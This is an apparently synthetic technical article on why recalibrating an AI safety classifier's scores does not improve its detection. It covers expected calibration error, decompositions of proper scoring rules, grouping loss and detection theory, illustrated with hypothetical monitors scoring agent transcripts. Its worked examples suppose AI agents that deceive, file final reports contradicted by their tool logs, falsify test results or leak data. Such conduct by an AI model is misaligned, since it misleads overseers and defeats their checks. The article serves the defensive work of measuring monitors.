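# Calibration and Discrimination in AI Safety Classifiers: Why Recalibrating a Score Does Not Improve Detection

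## What a safety classifier reports, and two ways to judge it

A safety classifier is an automated system that scores a piece of AI traffic, such as a user's request or a model's answer, for how likely it is to be harmful or deceptive. AI companies run these classifiers alongside chatbots and coding agents to block dangerous requests, and researchers build them to catch models that lie or sabotage their work. The scores can be judged on calibration and discrimination. Scores are well calibrated if they match observed frequencies, so that about 20% of the cases scored at 20% turn out to be harmful. Discrimination is how well the scores separate harmful cases from harmless ones. A simple mathematical correction, fitted to labelled examples, can often repair poor calibration, but it does not improve detection because two cases that the classifier scored alike still share a score after the correction.

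### From input to flag

Some classifiers take in only the user's prompt, and others also take in the model's response. Guard models are language models trained for this kind of classification; *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tests nine of them. AI agents work through long tasks with software tools, and their monitors usually take in a transcript of the agent's steps, tool calls and results, sometimes including its written reasoning. A probe is a small classifier that takes in activations instead of text. Activations are the internal numbers that a language model computes while processing text. The model computes them anyway, so a probe adds very little computation.

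What comes out is a number, and each kind of classifier arrives at it differently. A guard model answers with a word such as "safe" or "unsafe". Before it picks the word it computes a raw value, called a logit, for each candidate, and Liu and colleagues turn the two logits into a score between 0 and 1:

score = e^z(unsafe) / (e^z(unsafe) + e^z(safe))

With logits of 2 for "unsafe" and 0 for "safe", the score is 0.88. The simplest probes multiply each activation by a learned weight, add up the results, average over the words of the input and convert the average to a number from 0 to 1. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe such probes, and more elaborate ones, for detecting requests to Google's Gemini models for help with cyberattacks. Prompted monitors are ordinary language models instructed to write down a number. *Back to Basics*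 (2026) uses a prompt that instructs the monitor to give a suspicion score from 0 to 100, where 50 means having no idea. According to the prompt, the score can be understood as the probability that the agent behaved inappropriately.

An instruction like that does not make the number a probability, and neither does a range from 0 to 1. OpenAI's guide to its moderation service describes each category score as the model's confidence that the content belongs in the category, but Liu and colleagues left commercial moderation services out of their study because outsiders cannot simply interpret such scores as probabilities. Some useful scores do not even look like probabilities, because they can be negative. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) ask a model whether it answered truthfully, supply first "Yes" and then "No" as its reply, and use the difference between the probe's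 scores for the two replies to detect lies.

The operator turns a score into a decision by setting a threshold. The classifier flags every case that scores above it and lets the rest pass. Kramár and colleagues chose their threshold on a separate validation set by minimising a weighted sum of missed attacks and false alarms, with the heaviest weight on false alarms in ordinary traffic. An operator can also set two thresholds and send the cases in between to a slower, better judge. In *From Detection to Decision*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) study this arrangement for detectors of prompt injection, which is text planted to override an AI application's instructions.

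Policy determines what happens after a classifier flags a request. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a system that sends flagged biology requests to a less capable model instead of the one the user asked for.

### Counting catches and errors

The target is the fact that the score should track. It needs an exact definition, because a score that tracks one target well may track a similar one badly. Hollinsworth and colleagues avoid "deception" as a target, since it depends on intent, and train their probes to detect statements that the model believes to be false. A true but misleading statement falls outside that target. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) brings together seven safety benchmarks whose "unsafe" labels cover toxic remarks about groups, immoral actions and harmful requests, among other things.

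Once the target is fixed, four quantities describe a set of cases and the flags on it:

- The base rate is the share of all cases in which the target is present.
- The detection rate is the share of harmful cases that the classifier flags. Other names for it are true positive rate and recall.
- The false-alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of harmless cases that the classifier flags.
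- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful.

A single accuracy figure does not distinguish false alarms from misses. On Hu's benchmark, the language model Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the benign items, while OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of the harmful ones.

Precision depends heavily on the base rate:

precision = (base rate × detection rate) / (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate)

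If one case in ten is harmful, a classifier that catches 60% of harmful cases and flags 10% of harmless ones has a precision of 40%. If one in a hundred is harmful, precision drops to about 6%, and reviewers spend nearly all their time on harmless cases. Attacks make up 88.2% of the test set used by Lan and colleagues, where the same two rates would give a precision of 98%. Precision on a benchmark is therefore a poor guide to precision in use, where harmful cases may be far rarer.

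The false-alarm rate depends on what counts as one case. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives an example for agents. Suppose a monitor checks a harmless task ten times, and each check has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm in the task is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, so the monitor may interrupt two in five harmless tasks like this.

### Calibration

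Write Y = 1 when the target is present and Y = 0 when it is absent, and write S for the score. A classifier is calibrated if, for every value s that the score can take,

P(Y = 1 | S = s) = s

A classifier is calibrated if, among the cases that receive the score s, the target is present in a share s. The idea comes from weather forecasting, and *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with a table of rain forecasts from 1920. On 15 occasions the forecaster put the chance of rain between 40% and 49%, and it rained on 8 of them, or 53%, so the forecasts in that range were a little too low. No single forecast could have shown this, because one wet day is compatible with almost any stated chance of rain.

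Analysts usually show calibration in a reliability diagram. Its horizontal axis shows the score, and its vertical axis shows the observed frequency of the target. Classifier scores rarely repeat, so the analyst sorts the cases into bins, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, and plots one point for each bin. A calibrated classifier's points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean that the scores are too high, and points above it mean that they are too low.

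Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |fₘ − cₘ|

Here N is the number of cases, nₘ the number in bin m, fₘ the share of those cases in which the target is present, and cₘ their average score. ECE is the average vertical distance from the diagonal, weighted by bin size. It runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The choice of bins can change the result a lot, so ECE figures from different studies are comparable only if they use the same binning.

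A second weakness matters more here. A classifier that gives every case the base rate as its score has an ECE of exactly zero, as Silva Filho and colleagues note. The definition applies only to groups of cases with the same score and doesn't restrict how the classifier forms those groups, so this classifier satisfies it by putting every case into one group.

### Discrimination

Discrimination is how well a score separates cases where the target is present from cases where it is absent. It is perfect if every harmful case scores higher than every harmless one, and zero if the scores have the same distribution in both groups, because a case's score then gives no information about which group it belongs to. Only the order of the scores matters, so a classifier that gives 0.002 to every harmful case and 0.001 to every harmless one discriminates perfectly, even though 0.002 is far too low a probability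 for cases that are all harmful.

Discrimination here is meant in the statistical sense, which is a detector's purpose and has nothing to do with unfair treatment. A moderation model can also discriminate in the everyday sense, by reacting to the mere mention of an ethnic group. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) deals with that problem under fairness and bias.

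ICLR Blogposts' *What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?* treats calibration and discrimination as independent properties. A classifier can do well on both, on neither, or on only one.

### Two detectors on the same transcripts

Suppose 100 of 1,000 transcripts are deceptive, a base rate of 10%. Detector A gives every transcript a score of 10%. Detector B gives a score of 90% to 150 transcripts, 60 of which are deceptive. It gives 30% to the remaining 850, 40 of which are deceptive.

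| Detector | Score | Transcripts | Deceptive | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| B | 90% | 150 | 60 | 40% |
| B | 30% | 850 | 40 | 4.7% |

Detector A is perfectly calibrated but useless for finding deception, because it gives all 1,000 transcripts the same score of 10%. A threshold below 10% flags every transcript, and a threshold above 10% flags none. An investigator with time to read 150 transcripts would have to pick them at random and could expect to find 15 deceptive ones.

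Detector B is badly calibrated. Only 40% of the transcripts it scores at 90% are deceptive, and under 5% of those it scores at 30% are. Its ECE is 0.15 × 0.50 + 0.85 × 0.253, or 0.29. Yet any threshold between 30% and 90% flags the 150 high-scoring transcripts, which include 60 of the 100 deceptive ones, a detection rate of 60%. The other 90 flagged transcripts are false alarms. They make up 10% of the 900 honest transcripts, and precision is 40%. The investigator with time for 150 transcripts finds four times as many deceptive ones with B as with A.

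Anyone choosing between the two detectors by ECE would choose A. Proper scoring rules, which are loss functions for probability forecasts, reflect both calibration and discrimination, but they too can give the better score to the detector that finds less.

### Harmful content and correct verdicts

A percentage attached to a safety verdict can mean either the probability that the content is harmful or the probability that the verdict is correct. Much of the literature on neural networks uses the second meaning, under the name of confidence calibration, as do Liu and colleagues and Hu in their work on guard models and moderators. The classifier's verdict is whichever answer has the higher probability, and its confidence is that probability. A guard model that puts the chance of harm at 10% therefore returns "safe" with 90% confidence.

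The change of target can conceal that a detector catches no deceptive transcripts, as Detector A shows. Read as verdicts, its scores label all 1,000 transcripts "not deceptive" with 90% confidence, and 900 of those verdicts are correct. Its accuracy is therefore 90%, and its confidence is perfectly calibrated. With a 50% threshold, Detector B is right about 60 flagged transcripts and 810 unflagged ones, an accuracy of 87%. Detector A therefore does better than Detector B on both accuracy and calibration.

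The two kinds of calibration can also give different results for the same scores. Suppose a guard model gives a 90% chance of harm to 100 outputs, 80 of which are harmful, and a 10% chance to another 100, none of which are. As estimates of harm, both scores are ten points too high, so the ECE is 0.10. If the scores are instead read as confidence in a verdict, the model has 90% confidence on all 200 outputs and is right on 180, or 90%, of them, so the errors cancel and the ECE is zero. Lan and colleagues compute ECE on the probability of an attack, so their ECE measures something different from Liu and colleagues', although the name and formula are the same.

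The right target depends on how the score will be used. It needs to track the classifier's mistakes if it is used to choose which automated verdicts go to a human reviewer, and deception if it is used to find deceptive transcripts.

### Three uses of "calibrate"

Safety researchers also use the verb "calibrate" for different operations. In statistics, it means adjusting scores until they match observed frequencies. For detector B, this would change a score of 90% to 40% and a score of 30% to 4.7%.

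In work on monitoring, calibrating often means choosing a threshold that keeps false alarms within a budget, and Gao uses the word this way. The procedure runs the monitor on cases known to be harmless, sorts their scores and places the threshold near the top of the list. It does not change the scores, so they need not be probabilities, but it does need enough harmless cases. If the threshold is the highest score among m independent harmless cases, the chance that more than 5% of future harmless cases will exceed it is at most 0.95^m, which falls below 5% only when m is at least 59. One of Gao's experiments had only 23 such cases, too few to certify even a 10% budget, and the monitor set no threshold. OpenAI's moderation guide also refers to thresholds when it warns developers that policies built on its scores "may need recalibration over time" as the underlying model changes.

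Contextual calibration removes a prompt's bias towards one answer. A guard model may favour "unsafe" because of how its instructions are worded. *UniGuard* (2026) explains how to measure this bias by giving the model an input without content, such as "N/A" or an empty string. The model's answers on real inputs are then rescaled to cancel the bias. If the model gives "unsafe" 80% for "N/A", a real message that also gets 80% shows no sign of harm beyond the bias, and its rescaled score is 50%. The method needs no labelled examples, but without them it cannot check its scores against how often messages are actually harmful. A corrected score of 50% therefore need not mean that half of such messages are harmful.

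From here on, unless otherwise noted, "calibration" means the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, and "recalibration" means changing scores to produce that match.

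## How proper scoring rules separate calibration from information

ECE ranks Detector A above Detector B because it measures calibration alone. The Brier score and log loss, the two most common proper scoring rules, compare each score with the case's outcome. Each loss is the exact sum of a miscalibration term and a term that depends only on which cases share a score.

### The Brier score and log loss

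Take a case with score s, and let y be 1 if the target is present and 0 if it is absent. The two losses are

Brier loss = (s − y)²

log loss = −ln s if y = 1, and −ln(1 − s) if y = 0

The classifier's overall loss is the average of its losses on individual cases, and lower is better. A score of 0.9 gives a Brier loss of 0.01 and a log loss of 0.11 if the transcript is deceptive, but 0.81 and 2.30 if it is honest. Brier loss never exceeds 1, but log loss has no upper limit and is infinite for a score of exactly 0 on a deceptive transcript. A few confident mistakes can therefore dominate the average log loss, as Silva Filho and colleagues point out. Machine-learning engineers also call log loss cross-entropy and often train neural networks to minimise it.

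The squared loss comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that existing ways of grading forecasts tempted forecasters into "hedging" or "playing the system" by announcing something other than what they expected, and wanted a grade that gave them no reason to do so. The original version adds up the squared errors for every category, including "no rain", so with two outcomes it runs from 0 to 2 and is twice the loss defined above. Many later authors kept that convention, but all figures below use the 0-to-1 version.

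A scoring rule is proper if stating the true probability gives the lowest expected loss, and strictly proper if every other statement gives a higher one. To see that Brier loss is strictly proper, suppose the target is present with probability q and the classifier states s. The expected loss is

q(1 − s)² + (1 − q)s² = (s − q)² + q(1 − q)

The classifier's stated probability s affects only the term (s − q)², which is zero when s = q and positive otherwise. The expected log loss is −q ln s − (1 − q) ln(1 − s), and its derivative with respect to s is (s − q) / (s(1 − s)). This derivative is negative when s is below q and positive when s is above it, so the expected log loss is also lowest at s = q.

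Some natural-looking losses fail this test. The absolute error |s − y|, for example, has expected value q + s(1 − 2q), which is linear in s. If q is 0.4, the expected loss rises with s, so a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 40% minimises it by announcing 0%. Selecting classifiers by absolute error would therefore favour overconfident ones.

### Calibration loss and refinement loss

Each expected loss above is the sum of a divergence d(s, q), which is the extra expected loss from stating s when the truth is q, and an entropy e(q), which is the expected loss that remains even if the forecaster states q.

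| Loss | Divergence d(s, q) | Entropy e(q) |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | (s − q)² | q(1 − q) |
| Log | q ln(q/s) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − s)) | −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q) |

The divergence for log loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and its entropy is Shannon's entropy from information theory.

Now collect all the cases that received the same score s. The target is present in some share of them, C = P(Y = 1 | S = s), which is the calibrated score. For the transcripts that Detector B scores at 90%, C is 40%. Within the group the classifier states s while the true frequency is C, so the average loss there is d(s, C) + e(C). Averaging over all groups, and writing E for an average over all cases, gives

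E[loss] = E[d(S, C)] + E[e(C)]

which for Brier loss is

E(S − Y)² = E(S − C)² + E[C(1 − C)]

The calibration loss, E[d(S, C)], is zero if every score equals the observed frequency in its group. The refinement loss, E[e(C)], is zero only if every group consists entirely of harmful or entirely of harmless cases. Refinement loss depends on which cases share a score, so relabeling a group from 90% to 40% does not change it. Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, describe it as the lowest loss achievable by choosing one new number for each group. The best choice is always C under any proper scoring rule.

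For Detector B, the Brier arithmetic is as follows:

calibration loss = 0.15 × (0.90 − 0.40)² + 0.85 × (0.30 − 0.047)² = 0.092

refinement loss = 0.15 × 0.40 × 0.60 + 0.85 × 0.047 × 0.953 = 0.074

Detector A has only one group, whose score and frequency are both 10%. Its calibration loss is zero and its refinement loss is 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.090.

| Detector | Brier loss | Calibration loss | Refinement loss |
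|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.090 | 0 | 0.090 |
| B | 0.166 | 0.092 | 0.074 |
| B, recalibrated | 0.074 | 0 | 0.074 |

Detector A cannot tell any two transcripts apart, yet it has a lower Brier loss than Detector B, which finds 60 of the 100 deceptive ones. A also has the lower log loss, at 0.325, all of it refinement loss. B's log loss is 0.551, of which 0.288 is calibration loss and 0.262 is refinement loss. Replacing B's scores of 90% and 30% with 40% and 4.7% reverses the ranking. B's Brier loss falls to 0.074 and its log loss to 0.262, both below A's. B can still flag the same 150 transcripts as before, so its detection rate stays at 60% and its false-alarm rate at 10%.

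### Uncertainty, resolution and reliability

Meteorologists worked out the split first. According to Silva Filho and colleagues, Sanders showed in 1963 that the Brier score is the sum of the two parts now known as calibration loss and refinement loss. Ten years later, Murphy (1973), in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*, introduced the form that weather services still use. It compares the forecaster with someone who announces the base rate every time. If π is the base rate, then

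E(S − Y)² = π(1 − π) − E(C − π)² + E(S − C)²

Murphy calls π(1 − π) the uncertainty, E(C − π)² the resolution and E(S − C)² the reliability. Uncertainty is the loss from always forecasting the base rate, and it depends only on the data. Resolution measures how far the groups' observed frequencies spread around the base rate, and a larger spread lowers the loss. Reliability is the calibration loss, so refinement loss is uncertainty minus resolution.

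The link to refinement loss follows from the identity used to show that Brier loss is proper. Forecasting π for a group with frequency C gives an expected Brier loss of (π − C)² + C(1 − C). Averaged over all groups, this equals π(1 − π), the loss of the constant forecast π, so E[C(1 − C)] = π(1 − π) − E(C − π)².

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition* replaces Murphy's long derivation with subtraction. It uses the Brier losses of the issued scores, the recalibrated scores and the constant base rate. Reliability is the issued loss minus the recalibrated loss, and resolution is the base-rate loss minus the recalibrated loss. In the two-detector example, the table above contains all three losses because Detector A is the base-rate forecast. For Detector B, reliability is 0.166 − 0.074 = 0.092, resolution is 0.090 − 0.074 = 0.016, and uncertainty is 0.090.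 Detector A has the same uncertainty, with zero resolution and zero reliability loss.

### Which of two calibrated classifiers knows more?

Calibration cannot rank two classifiers that are both calibrated. DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, proposed an ordering for them based on imitation. One calibrated forecaster is at least as refined as another if a fixed rule, which may involve chance, can convert the first's forecasts, without any other information, into calibrated forecasts with the same statistical behaviour as the second's.

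Recalibrated Detector B is more refined than Detector A in this sense. Replacing both 40% and 4.7% with 10% turns B's output into A's, but no processing of A's constant 10%, random or otherwise, can recover which transcripts B scored higher. The least refined forecaster always announces the base rate, and the most refined says only 0% or 100% and is always right. DeGroot and Fienberg also showed that for calibrated forecasters this ordering coincides with sufficiency, a concept that the statistician David Blackwell had used to compare experiments. One experiment is sufficient for another if its results, with some added randomness, can simulate the other's.

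A more refined calibrated forecaster has a lower expected loss under every strictly proper scoring rule. But refinement is only a partial ordering. Many pairs of forecasters are not comparable, and different scoring rules can rank those pairs differently. Suppose two more detectors, both perfectly calibrated, examine the same 1,000 transcripts. Detector F gives 0% to 600 transcripts, all honest, and 25% to the other 400, which include all 100 deceptive ones. Detector G gives 80% to 50 transcripts, 40 of them deceptive, and 6.3% to the other 950, which include the remaining 60.

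| Detector | Brier loss | Log loss | Deceptive transcripts found by reading 50 | Found by reading 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0.075 | 0.225 | 12.5 on average | 100 |
| G | 0.064 | 0.249 | 40 | about 62 on average |

G has the lower Brier loss and F the lower log loss, and both rankings are valid. An investigator with time to read 50 transcripts does better with G, and one who can read 400 and must not miss anything does better with F. Because both detectors are calibrated, their losses are entirely refinement loss, but comparing refinement losses still does not determine which detector an operator should use.

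Foster and Hart found a similar asymmetry for bounded scoring rules, a class that includes Brier loss but not log loss. If a forecaster's calibration loss goes to zero under the Brier score, it goes to zero under every bounded proper rule. But an advantage in refinement under one rule may not hold under another. Foster and Hart give an example of two perfectly calibrated sequences of forecasts, one of which has better refinement than the other under the Brier score but not under another proper rule.

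Uncalibrated classifiers are even harder to rank. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, extended Murphy's three-part decomposition to any strictly proper scoring rule and any finite number of outcomes. Bröcker also linked resolution to sufficiency, which DeGroot and Fienberg had defined for uncalibrated forecasters too. If one classifier score is a function of another, the original score is sufficient for the derived one and has at least as much resolution. Bröcker warned that the original can still have the higher overall loss, because poor reliability can outweigh the gain in resolution. This happens with detectors A and B. A's score is constant and therefore a function of B's, so B is sufficient for A, yet B has nearly twice the Brier loss.

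### Grouping loss

Refinement loss has two possible sources. The input may leave doubt about whether the target is present, or the classifier may give the same score to inputs that a better classifier would tell apart. Separating these requires a third probability, Q = P(Y = 1 | X), where X is the classifier's full input. Q is the best possible estimate from that input. It is useful in theory, but nobody knows its value in practice.

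The score is computed from X, so C is the average of Q over all the cases that share a score. Treat C as the forecast and Q as the truth, and the Brier identity gives an expected loss of (C − Q)² + Q(1 − Q) for each input. Hence

E[C(1 − C)] = E(C − Q)² + E[Q(1 − Q)]

and the full loss has three parts:

E(S − Y)² = E(S − C)² + E(C − Q)² + E[Q(1 − Q)]

The middle term, the grouping loss, comes from giving the same score to inputs with different true probabilities. For Brier loss, it equals the average variance of Q among cases with the same score. The last term is the irreducible loss, which even the best classifier would incur on the same input. *Novel Decompositions of Proper Scoring Rules for Classification* (Kull and Flach, 2015) proved a decomposition of this kind for all proper scoring rules. Kull and Flach had introduced grouping loss in earlier work.

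Calibration guarantees only that each score is correct on average across the cases that receive it. *Beyond Calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) found a common misconception in the literature that a calibrated classifier outputs the true probability for each case. The paper illustrates the difference with a calibrated cancer-risk classifier. Among the patients whose risk it puts at 60%, 60% have cancer. But that group could consist of two equally large subgroups, one in which every patient has cancer and another in which only 20% do. The score would then be right on average but wrong by 40 percentage points for every patient.

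The same thing can happen to Detector B. Suppose that a tool's log contradicts the agent's final report in 50 of the detector's 150 high-scoring transcripts, and that 45 of those 50 are deceptive, as are 15 of the other 100. Suppose also that nothing else in any transcript helps identify deception. Then Q is 90% for the 50 transcripts with a contradiction, 15% for the 100 without one, and 4.7% for the remaining 850.

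| Detector | Calibration loss | Grouping loss | Irreducible loss | Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.035 | 0.055 | 0.090 |
| B | 0.092 | 0.019 | 0.055 | 0.166 |
| B, recalibrated | 0 | 0.019 | 0.055 | 0.074 |

Recalibration removes B's calibration loss of 0.092 but not its grouping loss of 0.019. Removing the grouping loss would require a detector that takes account of the contradictions.

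For log loss, Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, write the three parts as

E[log loss] = E[KL(C‖S)] + I(Y; X | S) + H(Y | X)

KL(C‖S) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the calibrated score and the stated one, and H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty about the target that remains after seeing the input. The grouping loss is the conditional mutual information I(Y; X | S), which measures how much someone who already knows the score would still learn about the target by examining the input. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado give the example of a classifier that scores everything at 50%, when half of the inputs have a true probability of 90% and the other half 10%. The classifier is perfectly calibrated, but its grouping loss is 0.16 out of a total Brier loss of 0.25, or 0.37 out of a log loss of 0.69 with natural logarithms. In both cases,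 more than half of the loss comes from information in the input that is missing from the score.

Grouping loss vanishes only if C equals Q for every input, meaning the score retains all the information in the input about the target. Developers commonly train a classifier to produce a score and then convert that score to a probability. Tasche (2021), in *Calibrating sufficiently*, showed that this two-step procedure risks a higher Brier loss than estimating Q directly, unless the score rises and falls with Q. A score that ranks some high-risk inputs below low-risk ones, or ties them, may not meet that condition, however well developers calibrate it.

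Loss is irreducible only relative to a particular input, X. A monitor that reads only an agent's final report usually has a higher irreducible loss than one that also reads the tool logs, because its X leaves out the logs. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado split the irreducible loss into a part that would disappear if the classifier had access to the underlying state of the world and a part that is pure chance. In the example above, 0.055 is the lowest Brier loss that any detector can achieve from the transcripts alone. A probe that also had the model's activations could in principle achieve a lower loss.

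### One quantity, several names

The literature on these decompositions spans weather forecasting, statistics and machine learning, and its vocabulary is inconsistent.

| Name used here | Brier form | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration loss | E(S − C)² | reliability, validity, calibration error |
| Refinement loss | E[C(1 − C)] | sharpness, refinement error |
| Grouping loss | E(C − Q)² | information gap loss |
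| Irreducible loss | E[Q(1 − Q)] | aleatoric loss |
| Resolution | E(C − π)² | sharpness |

The name "reliability" is confusing because the quantity grows as forecasts become less reliable. "Sharpness" is more confusing, because it has meant both refinement loss, which should be low, and resolution, which should be high. Sanders used it for refinement loss, while Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) use it for resolution in *Rethinking Early Stopping*.

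Tasche uses these terms differently. "Refinement loss" can mean the irreducible loss E[Q(1 − Q)] alone, and "calibration loss" can mean the whole distance between the score and Q, including the grouping loss. Recalibration removes E(S − C)² but not the grouping loss, so it does not remove all of the calibration loss in Tasche's broader sense.

### Reading a change in the loss

An update can lower a monitor's Brier loss without changing its discrimination. Kull and Flach constructed an example in which two models score eight cases, five of them positive. Both models give 0.9 to the same four cases, and the other four get 0.3 from one model and 0.4 from the other. Half of those four are positive, so 0.4 is closer to the actual rate of 0.5 and lowers the Brier loss from 0.250 to 0.235. The refinement loss is 0.219 for both models, so the whole improvement is in calibration. Any set of cases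 that one model can flag with a threshold, the other can flag too.

The loss can also fall while calibration gets worse. Detector B's average score is 39%, against a base rate of 10%. Kull and Flach call the part of calibration loss that comes from such a mismatch adjustment loss. For Brier loss, subtracting the difference from every score removes the adjustment loss, and this requires the base rate but no labelled cases. Subtracting 29 percentage points turns B's scores into 61% and 1% and cuts its Brier loss from 0.166 to 0.082. An operator who then replaced Detector A with the adjusted B would lower the loss from 0.090 to 0.082, even though A was perfectly calibrated and the adjusted B is not.

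Berta and colleagues tracked calibration loss and refinement loss while training an image classifier and found that the two reached their lowest points at different times. Engineers often stop training when the total loss on held-out data is lowest, but in this case neither part was at its minimum then. Berta and colleagues instead chose the stopping point by refinement loss alone and recalibrated afterwards, and reported lower test losses across several types of model and data.

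The base rate also affects the total. A constant base-rate score has a Brier loss of 0.090 when 10% of cases are harmful and 0.0099 when 1% are, so a loss of 0.01 can look excellent even if the score carries no information about which cases are harmful. Useful detectors are also harder to recognise when their targets are rare. Suppose Detector B still has a detection rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, but only 1% of transcripts are deceptive. After perfect recalibration, its Brier loss would be 0.0096, about 3% below that of a constant score. Log loss shows the difference more clearly, at 0.049 against 0.056, but the improvement still looks small for a detector that catches most deceptive transcripts.

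To obtain the split by Siegert's subtraction, an evaluator computes the loss of the original scores, of the recalibrated scores and of a constant base rate. Comparing two detectors by their losses after recalibration removes the advantage that Detector A had over B. However, the result is only as good as the recalibration. If almost every case has its own score, the observed frequency at each score is either 0 or 1. Replacing scores with these frequencies makes the refinement loss appear to be zero and the entire loss appear to come from calibration, even for a detector whose scores are random noise. Sorting scores into bins avoids this, but the parts computed from bin averages generally do not add up to the Brier loss of the original scores.

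Berta and colleagues instead fit a simple recalibration function and use the remaining loss as an estimate of refinement loss. If the function is too simple, some miscalibration remains and is counted as refinement loss. Even perfect recalibration would not separate grouping loss from irreducible loss. Perez-Lebel and colleagues observe that a classifier with a Brier loss of 0.15 may be as good as its input allows or far from it, and that the loss alone is not enough to tell which.

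## How detection theory measures what a score can separate

Detection theory works directly with a classifier's detection rate and false-alarm rate. A proper score gives neither, because it averages over all cases. Detection theory compares the distribution of the classifier's scores on harmful cases with the distribution on harmless ones. The less the two distributions overlap, the more harmful cases a threshold can catch at a given false-alarm rate.

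Acoustics Today (2021) traces detection theory to the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan, whose members wrote mathematical papers about ideal signal detectors in the 1950s. The psychologists David Green and John Swets helped extend it to human hearing and vision, and their 1966 book is still a standard reference. According to Landy's *Signal Detection Theory*, the same analysis is now used to assess baggage screeners and medical tests.

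### The likelihood ratio

Let f₁(s) be the probability of the score s among harmful cases and f₀(s) its probability among harmless ones. For a continuous score, these are densities. The likelihood ratio is

L(s) = f₁(s) / f₀(s)

Detector B gave a score of 90% to 60 of the 100 deceptive transcripts and 90 of the 900 honest ones, so the likelihood ratio of that score is 0.60 / 0.10, or 6. The likelihood ratio of its 30% score is 0.40 / 0.90, or 0.44. Detector A's only score has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it is no evidence either way.

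Bayes' rule connects the likelihood ratio to the calibrated score. If π is the base rate,

odds of harm given s = π / (1 − π) × L(s)

With a base rate of 10%, the odds before seeing the score are 1 to 9. Multiplying them by a likelihood ratio of 6 gives odds of 2 to 3, or 40%, and multiplying by 0.44 gives 4.7%. Recalibration assigned these same frequencies to Detector B's two scores. A change in the base rate changes the calibrated scores but not the likelihood ratios, as long as the distribution of scores stays the same among harmful cases and among harmless cases. At any one base rate, ranking cases by calibrated score gives the same order as ranking them by likelihood ratio.

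### The best rule for a given false-alarm rate

Likelihood ratios also determine which cases a monitor should flag. Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, distinguished two errors, rejecting a true hypothesis and accepting a false one. If the hypothesis is "this transcript is honest", the first is a false alarm and the second a miss. They left the balance between the two errors to the investigator. Their result, now called the Neyman–Pearson lemma, is that among all rules with the investigator's chosen false-alarm rate, the one with the highest detection rate flags the cases whose likelihood ratio exceeds some constant k.

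The proof compares the likelihood-ratio rule with any rival that has the same false-alarm rate. Cases that both rules flag don't affect the comparison, so only the cases that one rule flags and the other doesn't matter. Because the false-alarm rates are equal, the group flagged only by the likelihood-ratio rule and the group flagged only by the rival contain the same share of all harmless cases, ε. Every case in the first group has a likelihood ratio of at least the threshold k, so that group contains at least kε of all harmful cases. Every case in the second group has a ratio of at most k, so that group contains at most kε, and the rival therefore cannot catch more harmful cases than the likelihood-ratio rule.

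The lemma applies to any evidence, so it sets one limit for a detector that uses only a monitor's score and another for a detector that uses the full transcript. In 50 of Detector B's high-scoring transcripts, a tool's log contradicted the agent's report, and 45 of those 50 were deceptive. The likelihood ratio of such a contradiction is (45/100) / (5/900), or 81. A monitor that flagged exactly those 50 would catch 45% of deceptive transcripts with a false-alarm rate of 0.56%. Someone who sees only B's scores can reach that false-alarm rate only by flagging about 8 of the 150 high-scoring transcripts at random, which catches 3.3% of the deceptive ones on average. Even a monitor that reads the full transcript is limited by the overlap between harmful and harmless inputs.

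"Harmful" usually covers several kinds of behaviour. Neyman and Pearson pointed out that when the main hypothesis has two alternatives, the best region for detecting one need not be the best for detecting the other. A monitor tuned to catch agents that falsify test results may therefore be bad at catching agents that leak data. For a fixed mixture of the two, the lemma still holds with f₁ as the distribution of the mixture, but the best rule may change if the mixture does.

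### The ROC curve and its area

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold falls from above the highest score, where the classifier flags nothing, to below the lowest, where it flags everything. Detector B's thresholds give only three points: (0, 0), (0.10, 0.60) and (1, 1). Straight lines join them because an operator can reach any point in between by flagging a random fraction of the cases tied at one score. The slopes of the two segments, 6 and 0.44, are the likelihood ratios of the two scores. Detector A's curve is the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1), where any increase in the detection rate brings an equal increase in the false-alarm rate.

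The area under the curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. If the threshold is set at one harmful case's score, the share of harmless cases below it is 1 minus the false-alarm rate, which is the horizontal distance from the curve to the right-hand edge of the plot. Each harmful case accounts for an equal slice of the vertical axis, so the area is the average share of harmless cases that a harmful case outscores, which equals that probability.

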